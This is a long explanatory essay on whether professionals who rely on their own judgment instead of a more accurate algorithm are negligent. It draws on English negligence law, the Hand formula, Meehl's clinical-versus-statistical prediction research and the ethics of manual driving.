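# Is it negligent to rely on human judgment alone when a safer algorithm is available?

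## What negligence is and what counts as refusing an algorithm

Doctors, judges, drivers and officials make predictions about other people as part of their work, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour or whether a defendant will offend again. For some of these tasks, an algorithm (a fixed rule or a trained model) now makes fewer errors than the people who do them. Whether a professional who declines to use it is negligent is partly a legal question and partly an ethical one. For example, a radiologist reads screening mammograms at a hospital that has bought a reading program and validated it on its own past scans. The program is on her workstation, but she leaves it switched off and reads the scans herself, as she has for twenty years.

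English lawyers have considered a case close to hers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement of July 2026, covers unintended harm caused by AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, a law firm's summary, lists the statement's examples of people who might be liable for not using AI. They include a radiologist who does without a reasonably priced system that is extremely effective at finding cancerous tumours, and an auditor whose client has more transactions than any human could review. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, notes that the statement doesn't bind any court but expects it to influence judges. The taskforce's chairman, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is the Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales. His earlier lecture, *Damned if you do and damned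 if you don't* (Vos, 2024), discussed the use of AI as a problem for professional negligence.

### Duty, standard, breach and harm

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position, even if no harm was intended. An English judge, Baron Alderson, gave the classic definition in 1856, and *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles 2002) describes it as still good law. Under this definition, one can be negligent by failing to do what a reasonable man would do, or by doing what "a prudent and reasonable man would not do". Not using an algorithm can therefore be negligent if a reasonable person would have used it.

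A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable harm. A duty of care is the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm those whom one's conduct may affect. The radiologist plainly owes one to the women whose scans she reads. The standard of care is the level of care that the duty requires in the circumstances, and a breach is conduct that falls below it.

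The reasonable person is an objective standard. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that this lets people rely on a common level of care from strangers and spares courts from fitting the duty to each defendant's psychology or experience. Courts don't lower the standard for inexperience, but they do expect more of a defendant with extra knowledge, so a court would judge a radiologist who had read the program's trials as someone who knew what was in them.

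Courts compare a professional with an ordinary skilled member of the profession. Under *Bolam*, an English case from 1957, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho*, in 1997, made explicit that the opinion must have a logical basis. The taskforce's test is similar. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that a court would ask whether a competent colleague of similar seniority and specialism ought to have used AI for the task. The standard stays the same as tools become common, but what such a colleague would do changes.

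Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that negligence law, rather than the law of defective products, fits most AI systems because they are decision-assistance tools. They make recommendations to a person who then acts, and he argues that people keep their duty of care while using tools. When a professional doesn't use the tool, no product is involved that could be blamed for the harm.

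### Legal fault, moral fault and blame

Moral negligence is the same failure judged as a moral fault, whatever a court would say. Legal and moral negligence often coincide, but in several situations they don't.

A negligence claim requires an injury, and Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) stresses that a patient must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the breach caused her harm. If the radiologist leaves the program off for a year and by luck misses nothing that it would have caught, no patient has a claim against her. Yet she took the same chance with her patients as a less lucky colleague, and it is hard to see why luck should make her conduct any more careful. Courts also defer to professional opinion. If most radiologists leave such programs off and can offer a defensible reason, each of them is probably safe in court, but the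 profession's agreement does not settle whether the practice is morally acceptable.

Conversely, a trainee who does her best but falls below the objective standard can be liable, though few people would think badly of her. Culpability means deserving blame for an act, which is different from the act being wrong. Suppose the hospital's managers had circulated a convincing but false report that the program had failed its trials. Leaving the program off would still have been the wrong thing to do, but nobody could fault the radiologist given what she had reason to believe, and any blame would belong to whoever wrote the report. Philosophers disagree about when ignorance excuses a wrong act and when the ignorance is itself a fault.

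### Non-adoption, non-consultation and override

Refusing an algorithm can mean three things. Non-adoption is declining to bring an algorithm into one's practice at all. Non-consultation is declining to look at an available algorithm's output in a given case, as the radiologist does. Override is seeing the output and deciding against it.

An institution usually makes the decision not to adopt an algorithm, based on trials covering thousands of cases, the price, and the training staff would need. Adoption also takes administrative work. Berz reports that the National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for deploying AI and deems 20 of them legally necessary. A hospital that waits a year for better trials may be acting sensibly, but if it is mistaken, the mistake affects every patient it screens that year. A radiologist employed there has not refused the algorithm unless she had a say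 in the purchase.

Once the program is installed on the workstation, most of those costs have already been incurred, and checking its output takes seconds. Someone who doesn't check also gives up the one piece of information that might have shown her that the case called for care. So she needs a reason specific to the case for not consulting the program, and general unease is not enough. Berz suggests some sufficient reasons, at least for a tool that a competent body has recommended and whose workings are open enough to judge: the tool was unavailable, the patient fell outside the range of cases it was designed for, or the patient, properly informed, had refused it.

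Overriding an algorithm differs from never using one, because the doctor has consulted it. She has two readings of the case, and she may know something the algorithm had no data on. Berz therefore separates a duty to use a tool from a duty to follow its output, and argues that a recommendation cannot readily create a duty to comply if nobody can question it in clinical terms. Following the output can even be careless. Clyde & Co warn that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs properly also risks a finding of negligence. Whether an override is negligent therefore depends on how good the doctor's reasons are in that case, and the tool's general record is only one of the things she has to weigh.

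### Missed cases and false alarms

Before anyone can base a duty on "fewer errors", they need to specify which kind of error they mean. A screening test can miss a case, passing an ill person as healthy, or raise a false alarm, flagging a healthy person as ill. A woman whose cancer is missed may die of it, while a woman with a false alarm comes back for more tests and has some bad weeks. A program can make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, and whether it is better then depends on how much worse one thinks a missed case is than a false alarm.

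When a disease is rare, false alarms also outnumber true ones. Berz gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have the disease. A woman with a positive result has about a 9% chance of having cancer, but a doctor may tell her it is 90% or more.

Berz points out that a model that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor. Developers rarely publish the comparison that would settle this. A program can also do well overall but badly for patients who were rare in its training data. Selbst counts the resulting uneven spread of injuries among the main difficulties AI creates for negligence law.

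### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to say exactly how much care is reasonable comes from an American case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from its pier in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker whose propeller pierced its hull, and sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, the attendant who lived on the vessel, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because the bargee was away.

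Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break loose, the gravity L of the injury if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

B < P × L.

In general, omitting a precaution is negligent when the precaution costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that loss. Perry (2023) calls this the conventional definition of reasonableness. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, a teaching text, defines a precaution's benefit as the amount by which it reduces the expected cost of accidents, so an algorithm must be compared with the care already in place. If a program finds 90 cancers in 100, its benefit includes only those the radiologist would have missed.

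Hand said there was no general rule about absent bargees, since the danger varied with the weather and how crowded the harbour was, and he remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless he had some excuse for being away.

Scholars dispute how well the Hand formula describes what courts do. Gilles notes that most American juries are told only that negligence is a failure to behave like a reasonably prudent person. Judges do sometimes accept Hand-type arguments. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* describes a claim against Scripto, a lighter manufacturer, in which the claimant compared the $50 million cost of childproofing with $200–270 million in avoidable fire damage. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that a jury could find negligence on those facts. According to the same article,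 McDonald's and Ford used the formula without success. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, argues that academics invented the test and that neither courts nor ordinary people think in its terms. *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?* disputes that origin, saying that the legal scholar Henry Terry drew similar factors from decided cases decades before Hand. It adds that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who never cites the formula, treats probability, gravity and the reasons for taking a risk as fundamental to moral thinking about permissible risk. That is some reason to take the formula seriously outside the courtroom.

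In English law the formula is a heuristic, not a legal test, as Berz says. Gilles finds that English judges weigh risks against precautions intuitively and without figures, and that outside workplace cases they may instead ask only what a reasonable person would have done.

### A screening programme in figures

To illustrate the formula, suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. The radiologist reading alone misses 15 of them, and the program would miss 10. The program costs £2 a person, and each missed case costs £50,000 in later treatment and harm. The program also wrongly flags 6% of the 9,900 healthy people, compared with 5% for the radiologist, and each false alarm costs £200. The hospital pays the radiologist either way.

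| For 10,000 people screened | Radiologist alone | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people missed | 15 | 10 |
| Healthy people flagged | 495 | 594 |
| All errors | 510 | 604 |
| Cost of missed cases | £750,000 | £500,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | £99,000 | £118,800 |
| Cost of the program | £0 | £20,000 |
| Total cost | £849,000 | £638,800 |

The program prevents five missed cases in 10,000, so P is 0.0005. L is £50,000, so the expected saving, PL, is £25 a person. The burden, B, is £3.98 a person, made up of the £2 fee and £1.98 for the 99 extra false alarms. One could instead subtract the cost of the false alarms from the benefit, since it falls on patients and not on the hospital, and then compare £2 with £23.02. Either way, B is well below PL, so by the formula it is negligent not to use the program.

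Yet the program makes more errors than the radiologist, 604 against 510, so she would rank higher on overall accuracy. The program does better under the formula only because a missed case costs 250 times as much as a false alarm. That cost is a judgment about what matters, but the result in this example doesn't depend on its exact level. With everything else fixed, the result would change only if a missed case cost less than £7,960.

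The verdict depends on the radiologist's skill and on the kind of refusal. For an exceptional radiologist who misses just 10 of the 100 and flags 5% of healthy people, the program would add only its fee and 99 more false alarms. Once the hospital has paid a flat fee for the year, not consulting the program no longer saves the £2, so the burden of consulting it falls to £1.98. An override has to be judged on what the radiologist knows about the particular patient, rather than on the population figures. The program flags 684 people, of whom 90 are ill, so a flag alone means about a 13% chance of illness. A radiologist who recognises the suspicious patch as an old scar has reason to put the chance lower. Since a recall costs £200 and a missed case £50,000, under the formula she can reasonably dismiss the flag if she has good grounds to put the chance of disease below 1 in 250.

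A patient who sued would also have to show that the program would probably have caught what the radiologist missed in her case. If the program's ten misses were all among the radiologist's fifteen, it would have caught only five of those fifteen. Without further evidence, her chance of being one of the five would be one in three, which is short of the balance of probabilities. Her chances would be much better if the program missed different people. Running it on her stored scan might settle the matter, but Clyde & Co foresee trouble wherever it is hard to reconstruct what proper use of the AI would have produced. A hospital can therefore have been careless towards 10,000 people without any of them being able to prove that the carelessness harmed them.

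The formula leaves out consent. Nobody in the example asked the patients whether they wanted a program to read their scans, and Berz holds that patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis. The formula also leaves out fairness, because in its standard form it compares totals regardless of who is in them. In the example, ninety-nine healthy people get a false alarm they would otherwise have avoided so that five fewer ill people go undetected, and the result would be the same if all the program's remaining misses fell on one ethnic group. The formula also makes no provision for people harmed by a reasonable system. Selbst worries that AI may reduce injuries overall while the people it still injures lose their claims because no operator was at fault. Finally, the formula omits any value there may be in having the decision made by a human who can give reasons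 and answer for them.

### Five positions

People who agree on every figure in the table can still disagree about the radiologist, and their views fall into five broad positions. One is that professionals must use the more accurate method because the person they decide about, the decision subject, is harmed by their avoidable errors. A related position is that once driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people who drive themselves expose others to a risk they have no right to impose. Berz holds that average accuracy alone doesn't create a duty to use a tool, which must also have regulatory approval, institutional endorsement (a competent body's finding that it is fit for a stated use) and enough transparency for a doctor to judge it. Defenders of autonomy say the answer depends on who bears the risk, and allow people more freedom to refuse a safer machine for themselves than on behalf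 of someone else. The fifth position is that human beings should keep making certain judgments about people, even if this makes those judgments somewhat less accurate.

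## The case that professionals must use the more accurate method

The oldest argument that professionals do wrong by refusing an algorithm comes from psychology, where the algorithms were mostly short equations a clerk could work out by hand. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a prediction about a person from a set of facts. In unaided judgment, which Meehl called clinical, someone thinks the facts over, often with colleagues, and forms a view. In algorithmic prediction, which he called statistical, a fixed rule such as an equation or a table of past cases turns the facts into a prediction.

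In *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove and Lloyd single out Meehl's distinction between gathering data and combining them. Meehl asked only whether a person or a rule combines the data better. People can gather the data for either method. A nurse's note that a patient is withdrawn, for example, can go into an equation like any other fact.

### The early comparisons

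Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, identify a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist E. W. Burgess as the first comparison of the two methods. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every prisoner.

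In 1943 the psychologist T. R. Sarbin compared university counsellors' predictions of students' first-year marks with those of an equation that used only aptitude test scores and school grades. The counsellors had both, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home life, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and significantly less accurate for men.

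The gap was much wider in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. M. P. Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how well patients would respond, and weighted the items by judgment, based on earlier research. Psychiatric staff made their own predictions at a conference before treatment began.

| Outcome of treatment | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
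| No improvement | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slight improvement | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Improvement | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Great improvement | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Many of the scale's 30 items were the psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. The psychiatrists therefore supplied much of the scale's information, but were less accurate when they combined the same sort of information themselves.

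Meehl found about 20 such studies by 1954. The rule did at least as well in all but one, and a reviewer later showed that the exception was a tie. Meehl restated the case in the journal *Science* in 1989, with the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust.

### The meta-analysis of 136 studies

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, is the fullest test of Meehl's claim. It is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. Grove and Meehl had described its method and main results four years earlier. The team looked for every study in English since the 1920s that predicted something about health or human behaviour and gave the accuracy of both a person and a rule. They found 136 studies, containing 617 comparisons. The outcomes ranged from medical diagnoses to parole violations, business failures and football results,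 and the people predicting them ranged from complete novices to medical specialists.

The review excluded studies in which the two methods were applied to different people, or in which the professionals could skip hard cases that the rule had to predict. In most of the remaining studies, the professionals had more information than the rule, and the rule never had more. So when the rule was more accurate, it can't have been because it had more information.

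The studies had measured accuracy in different ways, so Grove and colleagues converted each result to a common scale and took the median difference within each study. They counted one method as clearly more accurate if the difference was at least 0.1, which is roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The rule was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the professionals in 8, with no clear difference in the other 64. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. Grove and colleagues put the share of studies that clearly favored the rule at between 33% and 47%, depending on the analysis, so 64 out of 136 is at the top of their range. In a later preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share that favored the professionals at no more than 5%, though 8 out of 136 is nearer 6%.

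Grove and Meehl had hoped to find fields where people do better than the rule, but found none. The eight cases where people did better had no subject or profession in common, and they attributed these to chance and to the professionals' extra information. Experience and years of training made little difference to how well people did compared with the rule.

This evidence is strong, but it supports less than its defenders sometimes claim. In nearly half the studies, the two methods were about equally accurate. A professional who used her own judgment there may have wasted money, but she did not expose anyone to more errors. The studies also mostly tested how well each method combined facts that someone had already recorded. A program that reads mammograms has to find the suspicious patch as well as weigh it, so the parole and shock-therapy studies can't show that it reads scans better than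 a radiologist, and it needs its own trials. The older research does give a reason to doubt professionals who are sure they would be more accurate than a rule but haven't checked.

### Why simple rules do well

Formulas are more accurate than professionals largely because they are consistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their answers to a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, he fitted an equation to predict the clinician's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. When he checked the equations against the diagnoses, each was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The clinicians weighted the test scores sensibly on the whole, but they didn't apply the same weights to every patient, as the equations did. Grove and Meehl say that the effect is small but that researchers have repeated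 it in 15 studies.

The exact weights matter little. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes 1979) presents evidence that a rule giving every factor the same weight still beats clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome from numerical facts. For example, if test scores and school grades both tend to go with later success, and with each other, most reasonable weights will rank students in much the same order. Weights fitted to data did best in the meta-analysis, but a crude rule that someone applies consistently can still beat a subtle one that varies with the time of day and the user's mood.

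Another part of the explanation is that someone who maintains a formula can compare its predictions with what happened and correct it, whereas a clinician often never learns how a patient fared. Even when clinicians do get feedback, it helps less than one would expect. In an earlier study, Goldberg told judges immediately after each of 861 trials whether they had been right, and they still did not come close to the accuracy of an equation that gave four variables equal weight. Grove and Meehl add that a clinician may not reliably apply what she learns from her mistakes, while a statistician who adds the same lesson to an equation can be sure it will affect every later prediction.

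Professionals might reply that, instead of doing arithmetic, they reason from an account of the person's mind and circumstances. Predicting behaviour this way would require a good theory, accurate measurements, and some idea of what will happen to the person in the meantime. Nobody can foresee whether a parolee will lose a job or meet an old accomplice. A rule fitted to the record of past parolees doesn't require anyone to guess at such events, because the record already includes their average effect.

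### The argument from noise

Inconsistency between professionals matters as much as inconsistency within one person's judgments. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of like cases. It differs from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. If one measures each error by its square, the two add up exactly:

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors.

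Suppose prisoners of a certain kind have a 30% chance of reoffending. Half the officers who assess them put the chance at 10% and half at 50%. The officers are right on average, so their bias is zero, but each is off by 20 points, so their average squared error is 400. A formula that always gives 40% has a bias of 10 points but no noise, so its squared error is 100, a quarter of the officers'.

Noise is also unfair. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how the Pennsylvania parole board considered offenders with maximum terms of two years or longer once they had served half of the maximum. A fixed rule would have treated two offenders with the same record and prospects alike. If one of them instead stayed in prison because a stricter official happened to take his case, he would have a complaint even if the board's decisions were accurate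 on average.

But consistency is worth little by itself. A rule that refused parole to everyone would have no noise. A biased rule also makes the same mistake about the same kind of person every time, whereas someone who gets a harsh official may get a lenient one on appeal. An institution can also reduce noise without an algorithm by averaging several independent opinions, although that takes more staff time. The argument from noise therefore supports using an algorithm only if the algorithm's bias is small enough, or falls on people in an acceptable way. Still, because professionals' judgments are noisy, checking that they are right on average isn't enough.

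### From accuracy to obligation

*The ethical implications of Paul Meehl's work on comparing clinical versus actuarial prediction methods* (Dawes, 2005) describes Meehl's work as mainly theoretical and empirical, though Meehl also drew a practical conclusion from it. By 1996 he was stating that conclusion in moral terms. Grove and Meehl listed the stakes of these predictions, including students' careers, prisoners' freedom and the safety of future victims, and wrote that using the less efficient of two procedures in such matters is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". Robert Holt, a clinical psychologist who had argued with Meehl for decades, had by then conceded much of the point, agreeing that clinicians who thought they could predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer were foolish and "at times unethical".

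Grove and Meehl give their clearest moral reasoning in answer to clinicians who found statistics cold and said their relationship with a patient was personal. They cite Thomas Aquinas, for whom loving someone, in the moral sense, means willing that person's good. A professional who has power over someone wills that person's good by making the decision most likely to be right. If she chooses a worse method because it feels warmer, she uses the patient for the sake of her own feelings, which Kant's principle of treating people as ends forbids. A doctor who prescribes penicillin because it works better on average can still be kind when she talks to the patient.

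One can set the argument out as follows.

1. A professional who decides about other people must act for their good.
2. An available algorithm predicts what will serve their good more accurately than the professional's unaided judgment.
3. Using the algorithm costs no more.
4. No other duty forbids using it.
5. Therefore, a professional who declines to use it wrongs the people she decides about.

The first premise fits a doctor better than a parole board, which has to consider the public as well as the prisoner. A wrong prediction may keep a harmless person in prison or release someone who then hurts others. The argument still works if the board must act for the good of everyone its decision affects, but then someone has to weigh the two kinds of error against each other.

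Philosophers have defended the second premise as a claim about good reasoning in general. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout (2005) base a theory of how people ought to reason partly on the success of simple prediction rules. They report that on a wide variety of problems these rules are at least as reliable as human experts, and typically more reliable. They argue that the rules have worked robustly on real problems, some with very high stakes, unlike the absurd rules philosophers invent that happen always to give true answers, such as believing everything a certain swami predicts, which nobody thinks a sensible person should adopt. If they are right, an expert who trusts her own impression over a better rule is reasoning badly. The first premise is needed to show that this is also a moral fault when her mistakes harm someone else.

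People who reject the conclusion disagree about which premise is false. Berz doubts that the second premise holds for every doctor and patient, and he would reject the fourth for a tool that lacks endorsement or transparency. Defenders of autonomy point out that the first premise covers decisions about other people, so it doesn't apply to a patient who refuses an algorithm for herself. They would also reject the fourth premise if she tells her doctor not to use one. Those who want humans to keep making certain judgments reject the fourth premise more broadly, because they think we owe some people a human decision.

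The third premise fails if general reliance on algorithms erodes skills that professionals will need later, because that loss is also a drawback. The argument for giving up human driving needs a different first premise, because drivers don't act for the good of pedestrians as doctors act for patients. Drivers do have a duty not to endanger pedestrians.

Someone could also accept all of this and still not blame the professional. Grove and Meehl thought that poor education was probably the biggest reason for resistance to prediction rules, and that many practitioners didn't know that anyone had compared the two methods. Such a practitioner may wrong her patients without deserving much blame.

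### Cost, and professionals who think they are the exception

An algorithm often costs no more than human judgment, but not always. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much in staff time as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But Grove and Meehl mention a commercial service that charged about $30 to interpret a personality test. A clinician paid $30 an hour usually took 10 to 40 minutes, which cost $5 to $20, so an equally accurate clinician was cheaper. The argument still works if any extra cost is well below the value of the harm avoided, as it was in the screening example.

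Clinicians also objected that the studies did not apply to them personally. Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician needs grounds for thinking she is an exception. Suppose that 20 studies in her field tested five clinicians each, and only one or two of the hundred beat the formula. Unless she has kept a record of her own predictions, she has no good reason to place herself in the top 1 or 2%. An exceptional radiologist could show that she is one by having someone compare her past readings with later diagnoses. Without that check, she is relying on her own confidence, which less able colleagues may share.

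The same demand applies to the algorithm. Clinicians often said that a formula developed elsewhere might not suit their patients, but Grove and Meehl thought this a weak objection. If a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies, it could lose half of that advantage in a new clinic and still be ahead. A trainee or a clerk could settle the question by counting hits and misses over a few hundred cases. Grove and Meehl's confidence came partly from the finding that weights hardly matter, but that finding concerns short equations with a handful of factors. A complex image-reading model may lose much more of its accuracy when a hospital changes its scanners, so the count is more important now than when they wrote.

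A more serious difficulty is that a tool may accurately predict the wrong thing. Clinicians told Meehl that they wanted to change what patients did, not predict it. Grove and Meehl rightly answer that choosing a treatment involves predicting that the patient will do better with it than without it. But many tools predict only what will happen if things go on as before. A formula may be excellent at identifying which offenders will reoffend without showing which of them a training course would help. A judge choosing between a course and a prison term needs to know the effect of each, so the formula's accuracy doesn't give her a duty to let it choose the sentence.

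### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to always following the rule. Suppose a sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stand by the 84%. The equation doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare. But there are a great many kinds of rare fact, so a rule may leave out something decisive about a sizeable number of people.

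Everyone accepts the broken-leg example, but people disagree about how often professionals face anything like it. Grove and Meehl point out that a broken leg is unusual in two ways, because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that people in hip casts don't go out. A parole board that thinks a prisoner has had a change of heart can't be nearly so sure that he has, or that a change of heart keeps people out of prison.

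Grove and Meehl also argue that when a clinician and a rule make the same prediction, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference between their scores must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would score higher overall. The studies show that they don't, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians who depart from the rule because they think they have found an exception (a "broken leg") tend to be wrong.

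That conclusion goes a little too far. In the 64 tied studies, clinicians must have been right in roughly half of the disagreements. Clinicians in most of these studies also made their own predictions, rather than seeing a rule's output and deciding whether to override it. There is separate evidence on how overrides turn out in practice. Grove and Meehl concede that many disagreements involve no special fact and come from the clinician weighing the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. A few good exceptions could go unnoticed among these disagreements.

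A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a clinician and a rule each make a yes-or-no prediction in 1,000 cases. They agree in 800 cases and are right in 640 of those. Of the 200 disagreements, 20 involve a real "broken leg", an unusual fact that the rule doesn't take into account, and the clinician is right in 18 of them. In the other 180, she is only following a hunch and is right in 60.

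| Policy | Correct predictions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the clinician | 718 |
| Always follow the rule | 762 |
| Follow the rule except for the 20 broken legs | 778 |
| Follow the rule except for the 20 broken legs and 60 of the hunches | 758 |

The clinician is less accurate than the rule overall, but she can improve on it if she overrides it only for real "broken legs", decisive facts that the rule doesn't take into account. If she also overrides it on 60 hunches that she mistakes for broken legs, she does worse than if she had never overridden it. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians accept that the rule generally does better and set a high threshold for departing from it. They knew of no study that had tested this advice.

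The broken-leg example therefore justifies overriding the algorithm in some cases, but it doesn't excuse a professional who refuses to look at it. The clinician gets her best result by starting from the algorithm's prediction and asking whether she knows something decisive that it leaves out. If she never looks at that prediction, she can't tell which of her opinions depart from it and need this kind of check.

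### Whether statistics ignore the individual

Another common complaint is that statistics describe groups, while a professional has to deal with one unique person. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine being ill and hearing from a doctor that a certain operation might help. Any patient would ask how often it works and how many people die. If the doctor replied that these were mere statistics and that no two patients are alike, the patient would rightly feel that the doctor had dodged the question. In another example, a dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette once, but lets him choose between a six-chamber revolver with one live round and another with five. The prisoner will play only once and no group is involved, but he would be mad to think the choice didn't matter.

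A professional's opinion about an individual is uncertain, as a statistical prediction is, and she seldom knows how uncertain. The complaint is persuasive largely because people assume that attention to the individual yields certainty, though few would say so openly. The uncertainty of professional opinion answers the complaint as a point about prediction, but some people mean it as a moral point about respect for the individual, which no evidence about accuracy could answer.

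A real problem remains, because everyone belongs to many groups at once and the statistics differ between them. Grove and Meehl use Meehl as the example. An insurer could estimate his chance of dying within a year from the fact that he was a white man of 75. The estimate would go up if the insurer learned that rheumatic fever had damaged a valve in his heart, down if it learned that he walked five miles a day and had given up smoking, and up again if it learned that part of his heart muscle had thickened. Each estimate would be correct for its group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that is still large enough to give stable figures, but stability is a matter of degree, and the number of groups grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no facts can divide people into 1,024 groups.

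Professionals can have good reason to doubt that a tool's overall record applies to the person in front of them. A radiologist might say, for instance, that the program's trials included hardly any women who had had the same surgery as her patient. Unlike the remark that every patient is unique, this is an objection the hospital could check by looking at how the program has done on such women's scans.

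## The case against human driving once driverless cars are safer

Several philosophers argue that once driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people who go on driving will wrong the strangers they endanger, even if they drive well by today's standards. A cyclist overtaken by a driver gets nothing out of the driver's trip and never agreed to the risk, whereas a radiologist who refuses a better program endangers her own patients, who came to her for help.

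The case against human driving depends largely on what counts as a driverless car. Engineers grade automation from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5. At level 2, the car helps, but the driver must stay alert throughout. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but may prompt the person to take over. A level 4 car needs no human supervision under certain conditions, such as within a particular city, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere.

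### Drunk robots

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers, and that once the cars pose less risk to third parties, it should be illegal for people to drive. People arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but their right to risk other people's is much weaker. The public tolerates the danger of ordinary driving because nobody can yet have the benefits of motor travel without it, but its strong support for drink-driving laws suggests that it won't accept danger that travel doesn't require. In Sparrow and Howard's view, anyone who drove when a safer driverless car was available would be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because the extra danger of a human driver would also be unnecessary.

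Sparrow and Howard also consider a driver who takes the wheel of a car with a state-of-the-art driving system and severely injures a pedestrian. They expect the pedestrian to win a negligence suit if she can show that the system was much less likely to crash, either in general or in that situation. Her complaint would be about non-consultation, since the driver, like the radiologist, had a safer system and did not use it.

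In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) also argue on moral grounds for banning human drivers from regular traffic once driverless cars are significantly safer, with a compromise for people who love driving. They argue that the risk driving poses to others isn't negligible, and that people accept such risks only if they get something in return. If so, people now tolerate the risk in exchange for the benefits of driving, and safer cars would make that exchange better for everyone. They also note that a German driver can be liable for a crash caused mainly by excessive speed even on a motorway with no general speed limit, so legal permission to do something doesn't make it careful.

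### The riskier means to the same end

The fullest version of the argument comes from Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They mean only level 5 cars, whereas Sparrow and Howard think level 4 is enough. Their conclusion applies when four conditions hold:

- Driverless cars are as readily available to consumers as ordinary cars.
- They cost about as much.
- They are about as effective and reliable for the purposes people use cars for.
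- They impose less risk of death and injury on others.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. If one means to an end imposes a significantly higher risk of death and injury on others than another that is equally available, comparably effective and comparably costly, one must not use the riskier means.
2. Driving an ordinary car imposes a significantly higher risk on others than travelling in a driverless one.
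3. Driverless cars are at least as effective for the purposes of car travel.
4. So, once driverless cars are as readily available, driving imposes a significantly higher risk on others than a comparably effective alternative.
5. Therefore, once they also cost about the same, people must not drive ordinary cars for those purposes.

If the four conditions hold, the argument depends on the first premise, which is less demanding than it may seem. It doesn't require anyone to give up a trip, and it doesn't generally require drivers to take the bus, because a bus is often slower, less private and tied to a timetable. In the Hand formula, the burden of switching to a driverless car is close to zero, so even a small reduction in expected harm outweighs it.

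Critics might say that the premise would also forbid large SUVs, which are more dangerous to pedestrians than small cars. Bhargava and Berkey reply that an SUV can carry and tow more and protects its occupants better, so a small car is often a less effective or more burdensome way to meet the driver's needs. But they accept that if someone owns both a Hummer and a small car, and either would suit the trip, it would be wrong to drive the Hummer on streets with many pedestrians and few other vehicles.

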